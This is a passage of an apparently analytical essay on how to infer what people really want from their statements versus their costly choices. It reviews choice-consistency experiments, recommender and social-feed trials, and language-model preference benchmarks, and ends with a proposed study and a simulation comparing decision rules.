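Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, the chance to endorse six principles of consistent choice. Under one principle, someone who picks tea when offered tea, coffee or juice should also pick tea when offered only tea or coffee. Endorsing a principle had real stakes, because the principle could then determine which lottery the person received. People endorsed the principles about 85% of the time. They endorsed opposite rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything.

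The participants then chose between lotteries that tend to lead people to break the principles. Those who had endorsed a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a problem for anyone who judges whether people sincerely hold a principle by whether they follow it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a principle they had endorsed. Participants could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything alone. In 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the principle 47% of the time and dropped the principle 13% of the time. They left 37% of the conflicts as they were, and in the other 3% they changed something else. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version that charged people $1 for choosing without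 a principle, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last.

An online version with 500 people raises the possibility that some people revised their choices to obey a rule on the screen rather than to correct a mistake. It tested one of the harder principles, that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one you prefer. When people's choices conflicted with the principle they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether they had endorsed this principle or its opposite.

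Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, recruited 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later. When these 237 were shown two of their answers that conflicted, they revised them 46% of the time. When asked about answers that were already consistent, they revised them only 1.9% of the time, so they were not changing answers at random.

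By the end of the second session, people's choices contained 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible cases. One kind of inconsistency, which involved comparing an outcome with what might have happened instead, did not become rarer, so people did not accept every principle that economists favour. The researchers found no systematic change in how much risk people would take, which suggests that reconsidering made their choices less erratic without changing what they wanted.

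Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want if they deliberated fully and reasoned without error. They acknowledge that the procedure may push people towards consistency. Comparing revisions of consistent and inconsistent answers can't rule this out, because people whose answers already agree have no inconsistency to remove.

Newer studies suggest that how researchers present the conflict matters a great deal. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They removed the opposite rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better by contrast, and let all 237 participants review their choices whether or not there was a conflict. Their display also showed why someone might want to break a principle. For example, one lottery offered slightly better odds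 overall, but there was a 20% chance that it would pay nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who expected to regret that outcome might prefer the other lottery.

Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70% were deliberate and 30% were mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They concluded that people regarded violations as mistakes for only two of the six principles. People may not have understood the harder principles well enough to recognise a violation.

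A researcher who showed the carer the conflict between her words and her sacrifice would face the same problem. Asking her "You say your career comes first, so why did you turn down the job?" would encourage her to give up her statement. It would be fairer to offer her a reason for each side, such as bad timing or a change in her priorities. The researcher should also interview people whose words and actions agree, so that being interviewed doesn't suggest that something is wrong. Even then, she could become consistent by settling on either plan, and consistency alone wouldn't show that she had chosen the better one.

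### Recommendations fitted to people's ideals

Recommender systems allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can base recommendations on each of two inferences and ask people about the results. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train one system to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

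The main experiment had 6,488 participants. The main comparison used only the 2,504 who were assigned to one of the two systems and would have got a different article from the other. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so the later ratings didn't come only from people who wanted to read it.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
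| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more for the service that aimed at their ideals, although a company choosing between the services by clicks would have picked the other one.

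This is good evidence that clicks can be a poor guide to what people value in hindsight, but weaker evidence about whether to trust words or actions. The system for "actual" preferences learned to predict people's answers to a question, so both systems aimed at a kind of stated preference. The standard may also have favoured ideals, because someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may say that such an article made her better off even if she forgets it by the evening. Nobody had to give up much, and each person read only one article.

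Later trials have let people describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 56% of the posts in feeds built from an interview, compared with 50% in their ordinary feeds. Feeds built from a structured form did not do reliably better than the ordinary ones. Ellis and Huang's participants also struggled to write good instructions, so a poor result for stated preferences may reflect how researchers collected them.

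*Compass* (2026) tested a tool that prompts people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. Posts of the kind they had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% for people without the prompts. People with the prompts also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish whether getting more of what they had asked for was good for them.

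Some tests do not measure whether a system serves people's interests. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared pairs of feeds and picked the one with more content reflecting a particular value, such as one they had ranked highly in a survey. Such a test can show that a feed recognisably expresses a value, which is useful to know before asking whether the feed serves anyone's interests.

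### What language models infer from choices

A system might predict someone's choices well for the wrong reason. In an example from *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even though she waits longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that had learned what she values would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that had learned only the surface pattern would keep recommending family doctors.

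In the benchmark, a language model first sees a series of choices in which an imaginary user always prefers options that combine a value, such as avoiding harm, with a surface feature, such as formal language. The model then has to predict the user's choice when one option has the value and the other has the surface feature, for example a harmless option in informal language and a formal one that serves some other value. Nine models predicted that the user would follow the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Showing them more of the user's choices made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

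All nine models are now old, so the figure may not hold for current ones. The standard is also a problem, because the value and the surface feature predict the user's preferences equally well in the choices the model sees, so the evidence supports both explanations equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. When they told people which value a user preferred, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time. But they did not ask people to work out the value from a series of choices, so we don't know whether people would do this better than the models.

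Information about sacrifices could make the test fairer. Suppose the patient waits an extra month for a specialist who explains things well, but won't wait an extra day for a family doctor who doesn't. Her choices would then help separate the value from the coincidence, and researchers could check whether a model's inferences reflected the difference. They could also make the waits equal for some imaginary patients, to check that the sacrifice was affecting the model's inferences.

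These tests assume that people already have a preference to discover. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that shoppers often don't. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its price, neckline and material. Every participant needed an example or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

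Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark called CoShop, in which an AI agent helps simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books, with 100 shoppers in each category. Each shopper has a target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The agent has up to five turns of conversation and then recommends five items, from which the shopper picks one. Given a full list of preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time. When it had to help shoppers form their preferences, they ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any category.

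The agents asked many questions but usually gave no technical explanations. Sometimes the right item was on the list but the shopper couldn't recognise it. Replacing one model's item descriptions with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

CoShop shows why the timing of a statement matters. If a person states a preference before learning about the options, a later action may contradict it because the person has learned something, not because the statement was insincere. But CoShop can't show whether people's purchases served their interests, because it counts a real purchase or high rating as the right answer. Its shoppers also never change a preference once they have formed it, though real people might.

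### A proposed study

A study could compare statements with sacrifices directly. It would recruit 1,600 adults who spend at least an hour on the same app most evenings and can name something else they would like to do more, such as reading or exercise. An assistant could either leave the hour open, or block the app and reserve the hour for the other activity.

1. **Statement.** Participants read a description of both plans and say which they would prefer, and how strongly.
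2. **Costly act.** A week later, participants say in the early evening how much money they would turn down to keep using the app that night. The researchers draw an offer at random and carry out the result, so people who keep the app really do give up the money.
3. **Question.** The assistant describes both plans again, mentions what the person said and did, and asks which plan to follow.
4. **Trial.** Participants live under each plan for two weeks, in random order, and report on their wellbeing every day.
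5. **Delayed reflection.** A month later, an interviewer who doesn't know what any rule predicted goes through the person's records with them and gives a reason for each plan. The person then chooses a plan for the next three months.

The study would compare four rules. The first follows the statement. The second uses only the sacrifice, and leaves the hour open if the person turned down more than a certain sum. The third combines the statement and the sacrifice, allowing for income and past trouble with self-control. The fourth follows the statement and the sacrifice when they agree, and otherwise follows the answer to the assistant's question. The researchers would use 400 people to set the cut-off and the weights, then test the rules on the other 1,200.

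About 400 of those 1,200 should be people who have repeatedly set limits on the app and broken them. For safety, the study should leave out people with a gambling or drug problem, so its results would apply only loosely to the gambler. It should recruit equally from richer and poorer households and give a random half $300 at the start. The gift should have little effect on whether an hour of reading is good for someone. If people who receive it turn down more money to keep the app, a rule that counts dollars partly measures wealth.

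All four rules choose the same plan when a person's statement and sacrifice agree, so only cases where the two conflict can distinguish the rules. If a third of the 1,200 have a conflict, there will be 400 such cases. In each, the plan that the person later chooses matches either the statement or the sacrifice. The share that matches the statement would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

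| Rule | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Statement only | In most conflicts, people later choose the plan that their sacrifice pointed to, and report higher wellbeing under it |
| Cost only | It does worse for people who break their own limits, gets less accurate as the sums grow, or changes its answer after the $300 gift |
| Weighted mix | It predicts no better for new people than the statement or the sacrifice alone |
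| Ask when they conflict | People mostly repeat their first statement and reject that plan a month later, or they find the questions too annoying to answer |

The delayed reflection gives the asking rule an unfair advantage, because both rely on a person's considered answer. The researchers should therefore also compare the rules by the daily wellbeing reports, and by which plan people choose at the end of the three months, when neither plan continues automatically. A rule that did well by all three standards would have strong support. If the interviews favoured statements and the wellbeing reports favoured sacrifices, the researchers should report that the study found no winner instead of picking one standard afterwards.

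The interviews would also show how often people reject a plan that both their statement and their sacrifice supported. None of the four rules can detect this mistake. If it is common, an assistant should sometimes ask even when it sees no conflict.

### A simulation with known values

Before running the study, the researchers could simulate it, deciding which plan is better for each simulated person so that they know the right answer. Suppose each plan is better for half the people, and statements are right 75% of the time and sacrifices 85%. Some people also have cravings, which make them keep the app 60% of the time regardless of what is good for them. When a statement and a sacrifice conflict, the answer to the assistant's question is right 90% of the time. All these numbers are invented.

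| Rule | Correct for people without cravings | Correct for people with cravings |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 75% | 75% |
| Cost only | 85% | 64% |
| Weighted mix | 85% | 77% |
| Ask when they conflict | 93% | 87% |

The weighted mix is given information about who has cravings. For those people, it treats a sacrifice made to give up the app as evidence of what they want, because a craving can't explain it, and otherwise uses their stated preference. In this simplified version, giving up the app means accepting less money than the activity would normally be worth to them. Asking people easily outperforms the other methods, but only because the simulation assumes accurate answers. It would lose its lead in at least one of the two groups if the answers were right in fewer than about two-thirds of conflicts.

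A simulation can also show how errors in the interviews would mislead the researchers. Suppose a tenth of the people without cravings misstate whether they prefer the reserved hour or the open one and repeat the error in the interview a month later, while the interview is right for everyone else in that group. Judged by the interviews, statements would appear more accurate than sacrifices (85% against 78%), when sacrifices are in fact more accurate (85% against 75%).

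The simulation can't show how often real people's statements or sacrifices are right, because the researchers chose those numbers. It also can't show that a craving is a mistake. If a programmer relabelled the cravings as a love of the app, the rule that goes by sacrifices alone would score much better on the same behaviour.
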